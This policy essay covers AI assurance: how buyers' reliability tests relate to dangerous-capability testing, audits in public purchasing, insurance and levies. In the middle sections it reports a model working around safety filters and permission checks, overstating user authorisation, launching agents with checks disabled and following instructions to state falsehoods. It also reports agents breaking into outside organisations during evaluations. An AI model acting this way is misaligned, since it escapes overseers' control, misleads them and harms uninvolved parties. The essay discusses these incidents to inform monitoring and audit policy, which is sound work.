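
### Ordinary tests that find larger faults

An email that hijacks an insurer's assistant might make it send one member's file to a stranger, but a similar email could cause enormous harm by hijacking an agent that controls payments or industrial equipment. A buyer that pays testers to attack its own agent may uncover a weakness in the underlying model, which the developer then fixes for everyone who uses it.

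Brundage and colleagues' classification supports this view. It puts unreliable performance that harms a user and loss of control over an AI system in the same category, unintended system behaviour. The two have different consequences, but both can start with a system doing something nobody asked for.

In its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model in rare cases worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task and was not pursuing a goal of its own. An insurer would see this as a compliance problem, though a researcher worried about loss of control would see it as an early warning.

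A short test would probably miss such incidents, which occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. If the insurer's assistant misbehaved at the upper limit of that range, 1 in 10,000, a test of 500 questions would have less than a 5 per cent chance of catching even one case. At that rate, an assistant that took two million actions a year would misbehave about 200 times. The insurer's real rate could be higher or lower, because Anthropic's staff give the model different work, but monitoring the system in use is more likely to catch rare incidents than testing it once. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, auditors should check that customers monitor their agents for unexpected behaviour.

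Tests for liability and for catastrophic harm also overlap on honesty. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than its recent models to follow instructions to state things it knew to be false, when it judged that the harm would be small. An insurer could test for this by putting an exaggerated claim about waiting times in its assistant's standing instructions, then asking the assistant about waiting times. The insurer would be checking for misleading advertising, but would also learn something about how the model behaves under pressure from whoever controls it.

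Reliability testing overlaps with testing for catastrophic harm, but it doesn't detect dangers that come from a model doing exactly what a user asks. A correct answer to a hard virology question passes a reliability test, but in a dangerous-capability test it may count as evidence that the model needs stronger safeguards.

### What large buyers can demand

Large buyers can influence dangerous-capability tests without running them, by asking for the developer's evidence. TechTarget advises companies to require signed statements about a supplier's assessment of frontier risks (the risks of the most capable models), its tests of cyber ability, and its procedures for withholding, rolling back or restricting a model after testing. It adds that standards often shape what customers expect before any law does, as happened with SOC 2 reports on data security.

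Buyers' questions could plausibly lead developers to get outside tests. A developer that gets the same question from 500 large customers will want a good answer ready, and an outside test is one way to get it. Brundage and colleagues think audits would also help careful developers, who now pay for safety work while careless ones make similar claims without spending as much.

SOC 2 spread because a leak of the customer's data hurts the customer, so purchasing staff had good reason to read the report and reject a bad one. A developer's statement about biological weapons gives them no such reason. They may file it and never reject a supplier because of it, and developers would soon notice.

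Market pressure also doesn't reach every developer, since some have few customers to satisfy. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., which is building advanced AI without prioritizing sales to businesses.

### Defence and intelligence buyers

Defence and intelligence agencies ought to be the exception. A government that protects a whole population counts all $50 billion of harm in the example, so it should value the test at the full $250,000. It also has cleared staff, classified networks and more leverage over suppliers than an insurer does.

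Imperial College London's study of the British defence and security sector finds some support for this. Agencies seek assurance partly because an error could have very serious consequences, but also because they want the military advantage of effective AI and because policy requires some testing. Cultural resistance and barriers to sharing information are among the obstacles.

But "high-consequence errors" are mostly errors in the buyer's own work. If a system that sorts satellite images mistakes a hospital for a barracks, people may die, and the agency will want to know how often that happens. Measuring this is a reliability test with much higher stakes, and it wouldn't show whether an enemy could use the same commercial model to design a weapon.

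The government's interests are also divided among its offices. The officials who buy a system have a budget, a deadline and a mission, and they would gain little credit for discovering that the supplier's model might help terrorists. Other offices look for such dangers, including those that measure dangerous cyber capabilities under the executive order. So when governments pay for wider tests, they are usually acting as security authorities rather than customers.

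### After the break-ins of 2026

One might have expected the AI agent break-ins of 2026 to lead companies to broaden their testing. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. None of the victims was involved in the tests.

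Anthropic has raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures. OpenAI describes monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity by Astra.

No published survey, tender or contract seems to show that business customers began to demand wider tests because of the break-ins. Some may have done so privately, and purchasing rules usually change slowly.

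The explanations above suggest that most buyers would respond without testing for dangerous capabilities. A company afraid of its own agents would limit their permissions and check their logs. A company afraid of becoming the next victim would strengthen its defences, whichever model it buys, because the attacking agent would belong to someone else. Both reactions are reasonable. If customers started asking how developers contain their own agents during evaluations, that would be stronger evidence of a change, because containment would mainly protect people other than the customers.

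### Making audits a condition of public purchases

Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before buying. Accredited auditors would cover specified risks at a specified level of assurance, of which there are four. The first is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and the fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

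A health ministry could therefore buy the assistant only if the developer had passed a second-level audit that covered biological weapons. The ministry's nurses would gain little from that part of the audit, but everyone else would benefit because the same model serves all of the developer's customers. Partnership on AI's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* summarises a similar proposal to write assurance requirements into government purchasing and funding.

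This overcomes the buyer's weak incentive by letting legislators or ministers, who answer to the public, decide what the purchasing office must ask for. It doesn't overcome seller-pays bias, because the developer would normally hire the auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore also propose an official body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could, for example, have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated pollution readings.

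They acknowledge that some developers don't sell to governments, so purchasing rules can't reach them. There may also be too few auditors. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on assessing the safety of the most capable models. If every health and defence ministry demanded an audit next year, many developers would get a hurried one. Small developers might be unable to afford any audit and leave the market, which would leave ministries with fewer suppliers.

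Washington's dispute with Anthropic over military use raises another objection. A government that wants a model with fewer restrictions won't necessarily write a purchasing rule that rewards strong restrictions.

### Insurance and levies

Brundage and colleagues recommend that public buyers require developers of the most capable models to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI-related risks. They consider insurers well suited to pay auditors, because an insurer loses money if an audit misses a risk.

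Finding an insurer that will take the risk is difficult. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, says that insurers still struggle to quantify AI risk and hesitate to offer cover without exclusions. It notes that before the 2008 financial crisis insurers covered mortgage products they didn't understand, and some later needed bailouts. Partnership on AI concludes that insurance will mainly address legal liability and doesn't suit every kind of AI risk. Brundage and colleagues themselves expect insurance to work best for the operational risks of using AI.

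Insurance, like the buyer's balance sheet, can cover only a small part of a catastrophic loss. The clauses that Armilla describes often require cover of more than 10 million per claim. A $10 million policy would pay for 0.02 per cent of a $50 billion catastrophe, and the insurer would base its testing budget on the $10 million it could lose. Compulsory insurance could greatly improve tests for discrimination, data leaks and wrong answers but barely change dangerous-capability tests.

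A levy would solve this problem. Brundage and colleagues list payments by business users in high-stakes or regulated sectors as one way to fund audits, without choosing among the options. If 20,000 such companies each spent $100,000 a year on AI models, a 0.5 per cent levy would cost each company $500 and raise $10 million a year for tests that no single company would commission. In the earlier example, halving the risk of catastrophe was worth $1,000 a year to a company with $200 million. Even a selfish buyer could therefore support the levy, provided that the others had to pay too and the tests halved the risk.

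The range of tests would depend on who controlled the money. If the companies paying the levy ran the fund, they would probably spend it on the risks in their own checklists, and the tests would be as narrow as before. If a public body ran it, the tests could be wider, but the companies would then be taxpayers rather than customers. A government willing to impose such a tax could collect it more easily from a handful of developers, as Koivula and Tlaie propose, than from 20,000 banks, hospitals and insurers.
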